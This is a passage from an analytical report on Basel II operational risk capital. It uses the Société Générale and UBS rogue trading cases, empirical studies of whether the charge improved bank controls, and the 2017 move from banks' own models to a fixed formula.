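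Banks therefore had to rely on judgement here as well. According to Shevchenko and Peters, they often accounted for controls simply by scaling their loss data, and then combined the sources by ad hoc rules. A bank that thought its controls had improved by a tenth might reduce its past losses by a tenth, and its capital would fall by the same proportion. The Bayesian method was more orderly, with an expert revising the estimated frequency after the bank introduced a new policy, but the expert still had to judge how far to revise it. *Practical Methods for Measuring and Managing Operational Risk*, a case study of two business lines and two event types at one large financial institution, suggests that active management of operational risk could bring substantial savings. This offers some support for the incentive the Committee intended, but the savings are modelled and come from a single institution.

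Some supervisors also limited how far the AMA charge could fall below the standardised one. Shevchenko and Peters mention a limit of 25%, for example. The small bank described earlier had a standardised charge of 0.84, so under that limit its AMA charge could not fall below 0.63, however good its controls were. It could free at most 0.21 of capital, worth 0.021 a year, or about a third of one per cent of its income.

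## Société Générale and UBS: rogue trading under the new rules, 2008 to 2011

In January 2008, when European banks could first use their own models to set their operational risk charge, Société Générale discovered that a trader had concealed positions that would cost it €4.9 billion. UBS, a Swiss bank, had been using such a model for more than three years when a trader in London lost about $2.3 billion in September 2011. Both banks absorbed their losses and survived. Investigators found many of the weaknesses that had ruined Barings at both, and there is little sign that the capital charge had led either bank to remove them.

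### Losses while the rules were taking shape

Two earlier cases came to light while the Basel Committee was writing Basel II. In February 2002 Allied Irish Banks announced that John Rusnak, a currency trader at its American subsidiary Allfirst, had lost $691 million over about five years. He had invented options that seemed to offset his losing trades, and the back office did not confirm all of these options with the supposed counterparties.

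In January 2004, five months before the Committee published the final text, National Australia Bank found that a group of currency options traders had hidden losses of A$360 million. The Australian supervisor raised the bank's target capital ratio to 10%, withdrew its permission to use its own market risk model and restricted its currency options business until it repaired its controls. The bank could escape these restrictions by controlling its traders better, an incentive that neither of the simple Basel II formulas offered. According to Blees's *Beyond AMA approval*, the bank had approval to use the AMA by 2009.

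### How Société Générale lost €4.9 billion

Jérôme Kerviel's job on Société Générale's Delta One trading desk in Paris was arbitrage, which meant holding two similar portfolios, one as a hedge for the other, and earning small differences in price. *Mission Green* (2008), the summary report of the bank's own inspectors, describes how he instead bet on the direction of European share indices and entered fictitious trades that seemed to offset the bets. He cancelled these trades before anyone asked the supposed counterparty to confirm them, then replaced them with new ones. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades of this type.

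Kerviel's bets made money at first, and at the end of 2007 he was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built up a position of €49 billion in index futures, betting that share prices would rise. The bank discovered it on 20 January and closed it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion. Subtracting the hidden profit gives the net loss of €4.9 billion.

The desk had a limit of €125 million, and Kerviel's last position was almost 400 times as large. But the limit applied to the net position, meaning purchases minus sales, so a fictitious sale cancelled out a real purchase. The bank had no limit on gross amounts.

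A Paris court convicted Kerviel in 2010 and ordered him to repay the whole loss. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages to €1 million because the bank's own failings had contributed to the loss.

### The charge before and after

European law let banks stay on the 1988 rules until the end of 2007, and Société Générale's finance staff were still calculating the old ratio in January 2008. The bank therefore probably held no separate charge against operational risk while Kerviel was building his positions in 2007, though it was already preparing to use the AMA. Société Générale's *2008 Registration document* (2008), published in March, describes the fraud and credits the AMA with helping to "define and deploy effective Operational Risk management tools".

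By the end of 2008 Société Générale was setting its charge with its own loss distribution model, which Basel II allowed only with the supervisor's approval. Its *2008 Pillar III Report* (2009) puts the charge at €3,621 million after a 7.7% reduction for insurance, or about €3.9 billion before that reduction. The model thus estimated that the bank's total operational losses, before insurance, would exceed €3.9 billion in only one year out of a thousand, yet the bank had just lost €4.9 billion to one trader. A single loss cannot prove a model wrong, but given how uncertain such estimates are, it is much more likely that the figure was too low than that the bank had suffered a loss expected once in a thousand years.

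Société Générale absorbed the loss without capital from an operational risk charge. The €4.9 billion was less than a fifth of its shareholders' equity, and the group still reported a net profit of €947 million for 2007. On the day it disclosed the fraud, it announced plans to raise €5.5 billion from investors, according to the Mail & Guardian's *French bank hit by €4,9-billion fraud* (2008). The new money was to cover losses in the credit markets as well as the fraud.

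A capital charge of €3.6 billion in 2007 might have left the bank with more capital when the fraud was discovered. The bank would still have needed to find new money, because a bank that pays for a fraud out of its required capital has to replace that capital.

### Seventy-four alerts

Société Générale's inspectors found 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, but could not establish a link for the other ten. They judged that further investigation of any of the 39 could have exposed him.

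The control staff nearly always followed their procedures, and the inspectors found only three exceptions. The procedures required staff to resolve discrepancies, which Kerviel could do immediately by cancelling or changing the trade. Staff did not have to check his explanation or tell their superiors, however large the amount. In July 2007, for example, the accounting department found a discrepancy of €0.8 billion caused by five of his trades. It asked the operations department for an explanation, as the rules required, and accepted the answer that someone had entered the wrong counterparty.

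His managers had other warning signs. His direct superior resigned in January 2007 and the bank left the post empty for two and a half months, during which Kerviel built up a position of €5.5 billion and approved some of his own monthly results. The new manager had no trading experience and did not look at the daily register of trades, which would have revealed the fraud. Kerviel reported earnings of €25 million in 2007 from trading on the bank's own account, but the inspectors calculated that the trades he described would have earned about €3 million. Eurex, a futures exchange, wrote to the bank twice in November 2007 with questions, including one about the purchase of contracts worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours. The head of Delta One raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holiday four times, without result.

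The French supervisor, the Commission bancaire, reprimanded the bank in July 2008 and fined it €4 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the loss. In its decision, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), it also found that internal audit had already identified weak checks on confirmations and on cancelled or changed trades. The bank was slow to correct them because it underestimated the operational risk of businesses with little market risk. It had strengthened its control staff mainly in the activities it considered complex and risky, and Delta One remained short of control staff. In 2006 the bank automated a monthly check on provisions (accounting adjustments that change a trader's recorded profit) and then dropped the daily one. Kerviel later used provisions to hide his profits and cancelled them before the end of the month.

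The Commission bancaire credited the bank with repairing its controls quickly. Within weeks of the discovery, Société Générale planned to check gross positions, cancelled trades, cash flows and missed holidays, and to set up a transaction security department independent of both the trading desks and the back office. The loss alone was reason enough to do this. Still, by the end of the year the supervisor was accepting a capital figure from the bank's own model, only months after finding that the bank's controls took too little account of operational risk.

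### The calculation that exposed Kerviel

The capital requirement for credit risk, rather than the one for operational risk, played a part in the discovery. At the start of January Kerviel had eight fictitious contracts with another company in the group. He had the counterparty changed to an outside firm, and on 7 January the bank's daily system for monitoring trading partners showed an enormous exposure to that firm. Staff suspected an error and asked him about it. One of them later admitted that he had not understood the answer. Kerviel cancelled the contracts on 9 January, and the department considered the matter closed the next day.

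The finance department, however, had received a copy of the data on 8 January to calculate the bank's capital ratio. The copy still contained the fictitious contracts, and on 15 January they produced a far higher capital requirement than expected. Questions about that figure led to the discovery. If staff had pursued the first warning, they would probably have caught Kerviel more than a week earlier and with a smaller position.

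An operational risk charge could not have raised such an alarm, because no bank calculates it from individual trades. The credit calculation worked because someone with no stake in Kerviel's results had to look at what he had entered. The discovery also depended on luck, since he cancelled the contracts only a day after the finance department received its copy of the data.

### UBS, September 2011

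Kweku Adoboli traded exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like those of a company, on a UBS desk in London. Like Kerviel, he had worked in a support department before he became a trader. He took unhedged positions in share index futures and recorded fictitious hedges, many with distant settlement dates. Prosecutors said the fraud began in October 2008, nine months after Société Générale's loss became public. A London jury convicted him of fraud in November 2012, and the judge sentenced him to seven years in prison.

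UBS absorbed its loss more easily than Société Générale had. The loss was about CHF 1.8 billion, roughly 4% of shareholders' equity, and the group still made a profit of about CHF 1 billion that quarter.

The bank admitted that two controls had failed. One, which required staff to confirm trades with the counterparty if settlement was more than 15 days away, was no longer in operation. The other was the reconciliation of trades between the bank's own desks, including checks on trades that a trader cancelled or amended.

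The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial supervisor, fined UBS £29.7 million in November 2012, after a discount for early settlement. The fine was about 2% of the loss. The regulator found that operations staff saw their main role as helping the traders work efficiently, not as controlling risk. No one was disciplined when the desk broke its risk limits. Its profits rose sharply, by more than its reported positions could account for. When the desk asked the control staff to suspend $1.6 billion of profits and losses from the accounts, they agreed without challenge.

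The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, reached similar conclusions and criticised UBS for repeatedly raising the pay of a trader who had broken its compliance rules. FINMA had no power to fine under Swiss law, so it restricted acquisitions and new business at the investment bank and appointed an outside investigator to oversee the corrective measures. It also considered whether UBS should hold more capital against operational risk, and in October 2013 it imposed a temporary 50% add-on to the bank's risk-weighted assets for that risk. By then UBS had also paid large fines for manipulating interest rates, and FINMA based the add-on on litigation, compliance and other operational matters in general. The add-on is therefore hard to treat as a capital charge for the failings on Adoboli's desk.

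UBS is a better test than Société Générale of whether a modelled capital charge encourages prevention, because the charge applied throughout the fraud. It evidently did not lead UBS to restore the check on late-settling trades, which would have cost little compared with the loss. One failure does not show that the incentive never works, because frauds prevented by better controls would not become public.

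### The failings of 1995 and their successors

| Control | Barings and Daiwa, 1995 | Société Générale, 2008 | UBS, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | The trader also ran the records | Separate on paper, but traders could enter, change and delete trades | Separate on paper, but operations staff saw their role as helping traders |
| Reconciliation | Nobody matched Barings' payments to trades or independently checked Daiwa's securities | Staff accepted the trader's explanations, and nobody confirmed trades within the group | Checks on late-settling and internal trades had lapsed or failed |
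| Alerts | Barings ignored its auditors, and Daiwa misled its regulators | 74 internal alerts and two letters from an exchange | Limit breaches and unexplained profits |
| Supervision | No manager accepted responsibility for Leeson | No direct manager for eleven weeks, then an inexperienced one | Managers did not punish breaches or question profits |
| Cancelled or amended trades | Not a main method, since both traders falsified records directly | No check on them | Checks on internal trades did not work |

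Weak reconciliation, neglected alerts and poor supervision recur in every case. Separation of duties improved, at least formally, since neither Kerviel nor Adoboli ran a back office as Leeson had. But Kerviel's trading assistant, who reported to the operations department, entered almost 15% of his fictitious trades. The Commission bancaire found that such assistants were not independent enough of traders in practice. The Société Générale inspectors suspected collusion but left the question to the courts, and Kerviel alone stood trial.

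Cancelled and amended trades were the new weakness. Leeson had needed an account to hold his losses, whereas Kerviel could keep a false hedge in the system for a few weeks and replace it before a check fell due. Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli all worked in businesses that were supposed to carry little market risk and so attracted less scrutiny.

### The supervisors' response

Supervisors responded to these losses mainly with instructions about controls. In October 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, which coordinated supervision in the European Union, issued its *Guidelines on the management of operational risks in market-related activities*. Much of the document seems to respond to Société Générale's inspection report. Under the guidelines, banks should limit the nominal value of traders' positions as well as the net risk, confirm and reconcile trades properly, and check that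 margin payments correspond to positions. They should also design reports that warn managers of suspicious trades, and take operational risk into account when setting traders' targets and pay.

The Basel Committee followed in June 2011 with *Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk*, eleven principles that cover the whole bank. The basic controls it lists include regular reconciliation and at least two consecutive weeks away from work, the holiday rule that examiners had pressed on Daiwa's subsidiary. Under the principles, banks should also look for businesses whose returns seem out of line, such as supposedly low-risk trading that earns high profits, a description that fits Leeson's and Kerviel's trading.

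The European guidelines and the Basel principles each specify things that an examiner can check on a visit, such as whether a bank has a limit on gross positions. A capital charge for the whole bank cannot do that, and neither document sets a figure for one. But the instructions depend on somebody enforcing them. When UBS discovered its loss, eleven months after the guidelines appeared and three months after the principles, a confirmation check that the guidelines covered had lapsed.

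### Since 2011

No bank appears to have lost more than $1 billion to a rogue trader since UBS did in 2011. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in London in 2012, but its managers knew of the strategy, and the dispute was over how traders had valued the positions. At Macquarie, an Australian bank, a junior metals trader in London hid his losses by a familiar method, entering more than 400 fictitious trades between 2020 and 2022. The trades cost the bank about $58 million, and the British regulator fined it £13 million in 2024.

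After Barings collapsed, three more rogue trading losses above $1 billion came to light at banks, up to and including the one at UBS, or about one every five and a half years. None came to light in the following fifteen years, which would have had about a 7% chance of happening at the earlier rate. This is modest evidence that such losses have become rarer. The cause is unclear because controls improved over the same years in which many banks cut back trading on their own account. The count would also miss any fraud that nobody has yet discovered.

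## Did the capital charge improve control? What loss studies show

Rogue trading losses above $1 billion may have become rarer since 2011. Large European banks had by then held capital against operational risk for several years, but that doesn't show the charge caused any decline. Researchers have often tested whether banks with better controls lose less, and most have found some sign that they do. It is harder to test whether the charge led banks to improve their controls, because that requires a comparison with similar banks that did not face it. Such banks are scarce because regulators tend to apply a new capital rule to all their banks at once.

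### Four ways a charge could work

A capital charge most directly encourages better controls when improving them lowers the charge and saves the bank money. Only the AMA offered this reward, since the other two Basel II formulas depended on income. Shevchenko and Peters point out that supervisors' approval of a model also had some publicity value, because it was a sign to the market that the bank managed operational risk soundly. If these rewards worked, losses should have fallen most at AMA banks, especially those short of capital.

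The charge could also improve control by leading banks to keep better loss records. Banks had to record their losses to qualify for the more advanced methods, and a manager who sees that one office makes most of the payment errors can do something about it. Recorded losses would rise at first, as they did between 1999 and 2003, and frequent kinds of loss would then decline. Control over concealed trading positions, which the records miss, would improve last.

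A third possibility is that a large capital charge gets the attention of senior managers. By 2016, 95 European banks together held €123 billion against operational risk. Attention could improve controls even where the formula gave no credit for them, so losses should have fallen at banks using any of the three methods, most of all where managers had neglected operational risk. Some large banks had already estimated their operational risk capital before the charge, so their managers learned little new from it. In 2006, JPMorgan Chase put its figure at $5.7 billion and Deutsche Bank put its own at €3.3 billion, or 14% and 24% of the capital each thought it needed.

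Finally, the charge gave supervisors leverage. Any bank could use the Basic Indicator Approach, but a bank needed its supervisor to approve its risk management before it could use either of the other two methods. If this leverage was what improved control, losses should have fallen at the banks that needed approval, whether or not their capital depended on their controls, and not at the other banks.

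### Weak controls and losses

Chernobai, Jorion and Yu (2011), in *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions*, traced most publicly reported losses between 1980 and 2005 to a breakdown of internal control. This is weak evidence on its own, because the file on a successful fraud will nearly always show a control that failed, and it contains nothing about firms that had the same weakness but suffered no fraud.

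Chernobai, Jorion and Yu modelled how many losses each firm had each month, using 925 losses at 176 firms (*The Determinants of Operational Risk in Financial Institutions*, conference presentation, 2009). Younger firms and firms with more lines of business had losses more often. So did firms whose share prices were volatile, or low compared with the book value of their assets, which are signs of financial trouble. Losses were also more common where the chief executive's bonuses and share options were large compared with salary. Firms with a higher proportion of auditors on the board had fewer frauds, but that comparison included only 23 firms with losses.

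None of these variables measures controls directly. The argument is that a firm in financial trouble spends less on controls, and the pattern across types of loss supports it. *The Determinants of Operational Losses* (Chernobai, Jorion and Yu, 2008), an earlier draft covering 1,159 losses, found that firms with heavy debt had more losses of most kinds, and that the link was about twice as strong for internal fraud as for everything else. But the effect of debt became very small when the sample also included thousands of firms with no reported losses.

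The size of losses followed a different pattern from their number. Firms with more debt and more volatile shares had smaller losses in proportion to their assets. Chernobai and colleagues suggest that good controls may eliminate small routine losses and leave the large unexpected ones. They also suspect that the sample was too small. If the first explanation is right, evidence that controls reduce the number of losses is of little use for judging whether they prevent rogue trading.

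Other researchers have used more direct measures of control. Work published in 2019 on American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, linked operational losses to supervisors' assessments of risk management. The losses may partly explain the assessments, since a supervisor who learns of a large loss is likely to rate the bank lower. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls Lower Risk*, avoided that problem by scoring the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed companies in 2006, before the financial crisis. The companies with high scores held fewer of the mortgage securities that later caused heavy losses. But the banks had chosen to take those risks, which is not true of rogue trading.

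The best evidence that weak management causes operational losses comes from a change in the law between 1996 and 1999, when American regulators loosened the limits on banks' business outside banking. *Business complexity and risk management* compares the banks that the old limits had held back with other banks, and with financial firms that the limits never covered. Operational risk rose at the banks that were newly free to expand, and the cases pointed to failures by managers. Bad management was not the only reason these banks became more complex, so this comes closer to showing cause and effect than comparing well-run and badly run banks at one moment.

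Weak controls also seem to last. Curti and Migueis (2016), in *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses*, estimated a high percentile of losses instead of the average and found that a bank's past losses predict its very bad years. The number of past losses predicted better than other measures. In *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk* (2023), they found that past losses remained informative after accounting for a wide range of financial characteristics. They suggest that a bank's record reflects things that are hard to measure, such as the quality of its controls and its appetite for risk.

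The link between past and future losses is a good reason to include past losses in a capital formula. It is less encouraging as evidence that the charge improved control, because past losses would predict little if banks repaired their controls after each bad year. The link is also weak evidence about rogue trading, since legal settlements over mortgages dominate the largest losses at American banks.

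### How much credit banks got for better controls

Whether the AMA rewarded better controls depended on how supervisors applied it. In *Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?*, Migueis (2018), a Federal Reserve economist writing in his own name, examined this for the United States, where the AMA accounted for 29% of risk-weighted assets at eleven of the largest banks in June 2017. The rule gave banks wide freedom, but regulators' guidance in 2011 and 2014 removed much of it. Banks were not to use scenarios to lower an estimate based on loss data, and could make only limited adjustments for their controls. If other banks' losses lowered the estimate, supervisors would look at it more closely.

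In effect, a bank's charge could not fall below a level set by its own past losses. A bank with a long record of losses could therefore improve its controls and see little change in its charge for years. The rule let banks ask for credit for protections other than insurance, but none had done so by 2018.

The regulators had reasons for this. Staff in scenario workshops know that a high estimate will raise the bank's capital requirement, and Migueis adds that banks fear a candid estimate of legal risk could be used against them if it became public. Self-assessments of controls have the same weakness, because a bank gains more from rating its controls favorably when its charge depends more on that rating.

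Deleting old losses can make a bank's model understate its risk, even when each deletion seems justified. After a large loss, a bank usually fixes the fault or leaves the business, so it can fairly claim that the same loss will not happen again. Suppose a bank loses 3 once every ten years, each time in a different business, and may remove each loss from its data once it has fixed that business. Its model then includes almost no large losses, yet the bank still loses 3 every ten years. American regulators let banks drop the small losses of a business they had sold, but made it much harder to drop the large ones.

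Migueis proposes to let banks forecast their own losses by any method they like, and to require extra capital from those whose past forecasts were too low. That would give banks a reason to forecast honestly for card fraud or payment errors, where forecasts can be checked against actual losses every year. It would do little about rogue trading, because a bank that forecast no large frauds would look accurate for decades until one occurred.

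The reward for better controls was therefore weak in the United States, and probably not much stronger elsewhere. Banks in several other countries relied mainly on scenarios, which gave them more room to lower the charge but no better evidence that controls had improved.

In 2014 the Basel Committee reviewed how 60 systemically important banks had applied its 2011 principles for managing operational risk. It concluded that progress was insufficient, even though it relied largely on the banks' ratings of themselves, which are likely to be generous. The weakest areas included identifying risks and managing change, such as new products and systems. Many of these banks had held capital against operational risk for about six years by then. But the review had no comparison group, and the banks might have done even worse without the charge.

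### Europe compared with the United States

Testing whether the charge caused any improvement in control requires comparing banks that faced it with banks that did not, as Conlon, Huan and Ongena (2020) did in their working paper *Operational Risk Capital*. Basel II applied to all banks in the European Union from 2007, although some, like Société Générale, stayed under the old rules until 2008. American regulators applied it only to a small group of very large, internationally active banks, so most American banks faced no operational risk charge and could serve as the comparison group.

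Conlon and his colleagues used publicly reported losses above $100,000 from 2000 to 2015 and left out the very large American banks that did face the charge. The sample had 69 European and 67 American banks, with 710 yearly observations in total. Because American banks differed from European ones, the researchers weighted them until the two groups matched in size, profitability and dependence on fees and trading in 2006. They then compared the change in the European banks' losses after 2007 with the change at the weighted American banks. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that losses in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the new rule, and the researchers checked that they had done so before 2007.

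Losses at the European banks fell by up to 90% relative to the American ones. The reduction appeared only at some kinds of bank:

| Group of European banks | Did losses fall relative to American banks? |
|---|---|
| Advanced Measurement Approaches | Yes |
| Standardised Approach | Yes |
| Basic Indicator Approach | No |
| Core capital ratio above the median before 2007 | Yes |
| Core capital ratio at or below the median | No |
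| Few institutional shareholders | Yes |
| Many institutional shareholders | No |

Losses fell at banks using the Standardised Approach, whose charge was a share of their income, so the prospect of a lower charge for better controls cannot be the whole explanation. Like the AMA banks, these banks needed a supervisor to approve their risk management first. Banks short of capital had the most to gain from a lower charge, but their losses did not fall, which points the same way. Conlon and colleagues think such banks were unwilling to spend money on systems and controls. They explain the shareholder result by saying that pension funds and other large investors had already been pressing managers about risk, so the new rule made more difference at banks without that pressure.

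The results therefore support explanations based on supervisors' leverage and managers' attention more than one based on the reward. They do not separate the effect of the charge from that of the rest of Basel II, which in Europe also brought supervisory review and public disclosure. *Basel II and Operational Risk* (Ongena, Conlon and Huan, 2020), which presents the same research under another title, reaches much the same conclusion, that capital, supervision and disclosure work together. A supervisor could in principle have demanded the same improvements without a capital figure, though banks might have had less reason to apply for approval.

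Banks also did not end up in these groups at random. A bank with good controls, or with plans to improve them, was more likely to apply for an advanced method, and its losses might have fallen anyway. Banks that stayed with the basic method were often smaller, and a small bank may have few losses large enough to reach the press, so an improvement in their controls would be harder to see.

### The 2008 crisis and the choice of banks

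The 90% reduction is relative to losses at American banks, so rising losses in America would produce it as readily as falling losses in Europe. Suppose a typical European bank's annual losses fall from 10 to 5 while those of a similar American bank rise from 10 to 50. European losses have halved, but if they had followed the American trend they would have grown fivefold. They are therefore 0.5 / 5 = 0.1 of what they would have been, a reduction of 90%. A 90% fall in European losses themselves would be hard to believe, because the rule was not meant to raise total capital and its formulas mostly ignored controls.

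The financial crisis alone could be expected to raise American losses after 2007. In *U.S. Banking Sector Operational Losses and the Macroeconomic Environment*, Abdymomunov, Curti and Mihov (2020) used confidential data that large American companies report to their supervisors. They found that losses increased in bad economic conditions, largely because very large losses became more frequent and more severe. The increase was especially large for losses from failing clients or selling them flawed products. The crisis hit Europe too, and the method removes effects that were equal in both groups, but it does not remove the additional effect of the crisis in America.

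Conlon and colleagues tested whether the crisis explained their result. The result held when they excluded losses arising from the crisis, including legal costs, and disappeared when they looked only at losses with external causes, which a bank's own controls should affect least. These checks make it unlikely that the crisis explains everything. But deciding which losses arose from the crisis takes judgment, and the check on external causes would miss an increase in losses from mistreating clients, which are largely the bank's own doing.

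The sample also excludes banks that did not survive from 2007 to 2009. These banks may well have had some of the worst controls, and leaving them out could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on which continent lost more such banks. A cautious reading is that Basel II probably reduced ordinary operational losses at European banks that had to seek approval, but nobody has reliably measured by how much.

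A simple comparison of the large American banks that used the AMA with the smaller ones that did not would be misleading, because regulators chose the AMA banks for their size and foreign business. Curti, Mihov and Frame (2018), in *Are the Largest Banking Organizations Operationally More Risky?*, found that the largest American banks lose more per dollar of assets than other large banks, so the charge would appear to cause losses. Prokop and Pakhchanyan, in *Business Environmental Determinants of Operational Risk in German Speaking Countries*, similarly found that more regulatory capital was associated with more loss events in a sample of about 800. This is probably because riskier banks hold more capital, since capital itself is unlikely to cause fraud.

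Comparing losses before and after the new rules can mislead. In the 2009 version of the work by Chernobai and colleagues, a variable for Basel II is associated with fewer losses of most types, but the data end in 2005, before any bank had to hold the capital. Banks may have prepared early, as the 2008 draft suggests in discussing a sharp drop in losses after 2001. But the drop also coincided with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American law on financial reporting and internal control. Recent years in such data also always look better than they were, because about half of the losses lasted more than 20 months and many had not yet been discovered.

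*Operational and Cyber Risks in the Financial Sector*, which compares countries, reports that operational losses are lower where supervision is better and larger after credit booms. Countries with good supervisors may also have better-run banks for other reasons. The paper also reports that internal fraud takes longer to discover than most losses, so a study that stops a few years after a rule changes will miss some of the most important frauds.

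### Why very large frauds cannot settle the question

All of these studies depend on ordinary losses being common. The 119 banks in the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise reported about 32 internal frauds a year in trading and sales. If the true rate halved and the frauds were independent, one year's count would be enough to detect the change more than nine times out of ten.

Very large rogue trading losses are too rare to show whether the capital charge improved control. Suppose one occurs somewhere in the industry every four years on average, so that five are expected in twenty years. Statisticians usually call a fall significant if a count that low or lower would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the frauds are independent and the rate has not changed, the chance of seeing none in twenty years is e^(−5), or 0.7%, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × e^(−5), or 3.4%, which makes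 4% in total. The chance of two or fewer is 12%, so only a count of one or none would be significant.

Now suppose the capital charge really did halve the rate, to one loss every eight years. Twenty years should bring 2.5, and the chance of seeing one or none is

e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5) = 0.29

A researcher would therefore miss a true halving 71% of the time. Longer records help only slowly.

| Years of records | Losses expected at the old rate | Highest count that is significant | Chance of such a count if the rate has halved |
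|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 22% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 44% |
| 80 | 20 | 12 | 79% |

Eighty years is longer than any capital rule is likely to last. Even if a charge stopped all such frauds, it would take twelve years without one for the result to become statistically significant.

The calculation also makes a quiet decade look like stronger evidence of change than it is. It treats the old rate as known, though there are only a handful of cases to estimate it from, and it assumes that frauds are independent. Chernobai and colleagues tested a version of the independence assumption that let each firm's risk vary with its finances and the economy. It failed in many of their tests on internal fraud, where cases clustered more than their model predicted. Clustering makes a quiet decade more likely to occur by chance.

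The 7% chance of fifteen quiet years since UBS depends on an earlier rate estimated from only three losses after Barings, at Daiwa, Société Générale and UBS. Another way to test for a change is to assume that the rate stayed constant and the three losses fell at random between the start of 1995 and October 2026, about 31.8 years. The chance that all three would come in the first 17 years, before the end of 2011, is then (17 / 31.8)^3, or about 15%.

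Starting the count after UBS also means that it begins with a quiet period. If the dividing line is the start of 2008, when European banks could first use their own models for the charge, one of the three losses came to light before it and two after. In January 2008 Kerviel built up the position that caused his loss, but he had been hiding trades since well before then. If his loss is dated by when he began hiding trades, two losses fall before the line and one after. Either count could occur if the charge had made no difference or if it had halved the rate of such losses.

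## From banks' own models to a fixed formula, 2014 to 2026

The Basel Committee began rewriting the capital charge while researchers were still testing whether it had improved control. In March 2016 the Committee proposed to withdraw the AMA and give every bank the same formula, and it published the final version in December 2017. The formula bases the charge on the size of a bank's business and can adjust it for the bank's past losses, including frauds. The European Union and several other jurisdictions have switched off that adjustment, so a rogue trading loss of any size now has little or no effect on the charge there.

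### Why the Committee gave up on banks' models

The Committee began in October 2014 with the simple formulas and did not change the AMA. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, quote its reasoning. Operational losses had become larger and more frequent during and after the financial crisis, yet the charge under the simple methods had stayed level or fallen. Those methods set the charge as a share of gross income, which tends to shrink in a crisis as losses grow. The Committee also thought operational risk did not rise in proportion to size, whereas the basic method charged every bank 15% of gross income. Nobody had recalibrated the rates since 2004.

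To find better rates, the Committee collected data from many banks and fitted a crude version of the loss distribution approach to each bank as a whole. It estimated the 99.9% quantile with the single-loss approximation, then looked for the items in banks' accounts that best predicted this estimate. Supervisors therefore based the fixed formula on the same kind of model it would replace, but did the modelling themselves.

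By March 2016 the Committee had also reviewed how banks used the AMA. The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) concluded that the AMA's complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made risk-weighted assets vary more between banks and had eroded confidence in capital ratios. It proposed a single method without internal models. In a press release, the Basel Committee (2016) said it aimed to balance simplicity, comparability and risk sensitivity.

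The strongest argument for a fixed formula is comparability. In the earlier example, 20 pooled rogue trading losses were consistent with any charge between about €0.75 billion and €59 billion. Two banks with the same risk could therefore report very different capital ratios, and an investor could not tell whether the lower charge came from better controls or a more favorable choice of distribution. The Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026), a letter to the Federal Reserve from a small standards group, adds that a bank choosing among models will judge them partly by how much capital they require.

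### The modellers' objections

Peters and his co-authors wanted to keep the AMA and standardise how banks used it. Peters and Shevchenko had spent years developing AMA methods, so they had a professional stake in the outcome, but they published their simulation settings, so anyone can repeat the simulations.

Their first objection was that the proposed formula made capital unstable. The 2016 version calculated a loss component from ten years of a bank's losses. The component was the sum of 7 times the average annual loss, 7 times the average annual total of losses above €10 million, and 5 times the average annual total of losses above €100 million. A euro lost in a fraud of more than €100 million therefore counted 19 times, while a euro lost to card fraud usually counted 7 times.

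Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses at a small, a medium and a large bank. Each bank had about 1,000 losses a year, of which ten on average came from a heavy-tailed distribution. Each bank's risk and business stayed the same throughout, yet its charge could more than double from one year to the next. One bank's charge could also be more than twice that of another bank with identical risks.

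The test was harsh on the formula because it gave all three banks a business indicator (the formula's measure of size) of €2 billion, although the large bank lost €769 million or more in an average year, which no real bank of that size could sustain. A second test set the indicator so that the formula and a loss distribution model both gave an average charge of €1.87 billion. The charge could still double, but under the 2016 formula that takes a single loss of roughly €3 billion, which the assumed distribution produces about once in 2,000 years. With heavier tails the swings were larger, up to three or four times the long-run average.

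Charges modelled under the AMA were hardly steadier than those set by the formula. In the earlier pooled example, one loss of €4.9 billion doubled the modelled rogue trading charge at all 40 banks, including the 39 that had not suffered it. Under the formula, at least, the charge rises only at the bank that had the loss.

The second objection was that the formula is less sensitive to risk. The AMA let a bank model each kind of loss separately, whereas the formula adds up all the bank's losses without distinguishing between earthquakes, cyber-attacks and clerical errors. It also drops scenarios and control factors, so it cannot respond to a new threat until that threat has caused losses. This objection is correct, but American supervisors had already restricted scenarios and control factors under the AMA, and for rogue trading neither rested on evidence that anyone could check.

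The third objection, from Peters and colleagues, is that if better risk management no longer reduces capital, banks will take more risk to pay for the capital they must hold. Goodhart made nearly the same prediction about the original charge, and the effect is probably just as small here. They also overstate the loss of incentive, since a bank with fewer losses would need less capital under the formula too. And in the European comparison described earlier, losses fell at banks using the Standardised Approach, whose charge did not reward better controls.

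Their warning about loss reporting is more persuasive. They call the formula "the most formidable disincentive to report losses", because a bank can ignore losses, split them into smaller ones or reclassify them as credit or market risk. Under the 2016 formula, a single loss of €120 million would have added €228 million to the loss component, while the same loss recorded as twelve losses of €10 million would have added only €84 million.

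### The formula of December 2017

The final version is simpler than the 2016 proposal. It has three size bands where the proposal had five, and every euro of recorded loss has the same weight, so slicing a loss gains nothing unless the pieces fall below the reporting threshold. The charge is

charge = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the chapter of its rulebook that contains the formula, builds the business indicator from three parts of a bank's accounts: interest, leases and dividends; services, such as fees; and financial results, such as trading profits. Each is an average over three years. The business indicator component applies rising rates to it, in the way an income tax does:

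- 12% of the first €1 billion;
- 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion;
- 18% of anything above €30 billion.

The internal loss multiplier then compares the bank's losses with its size:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

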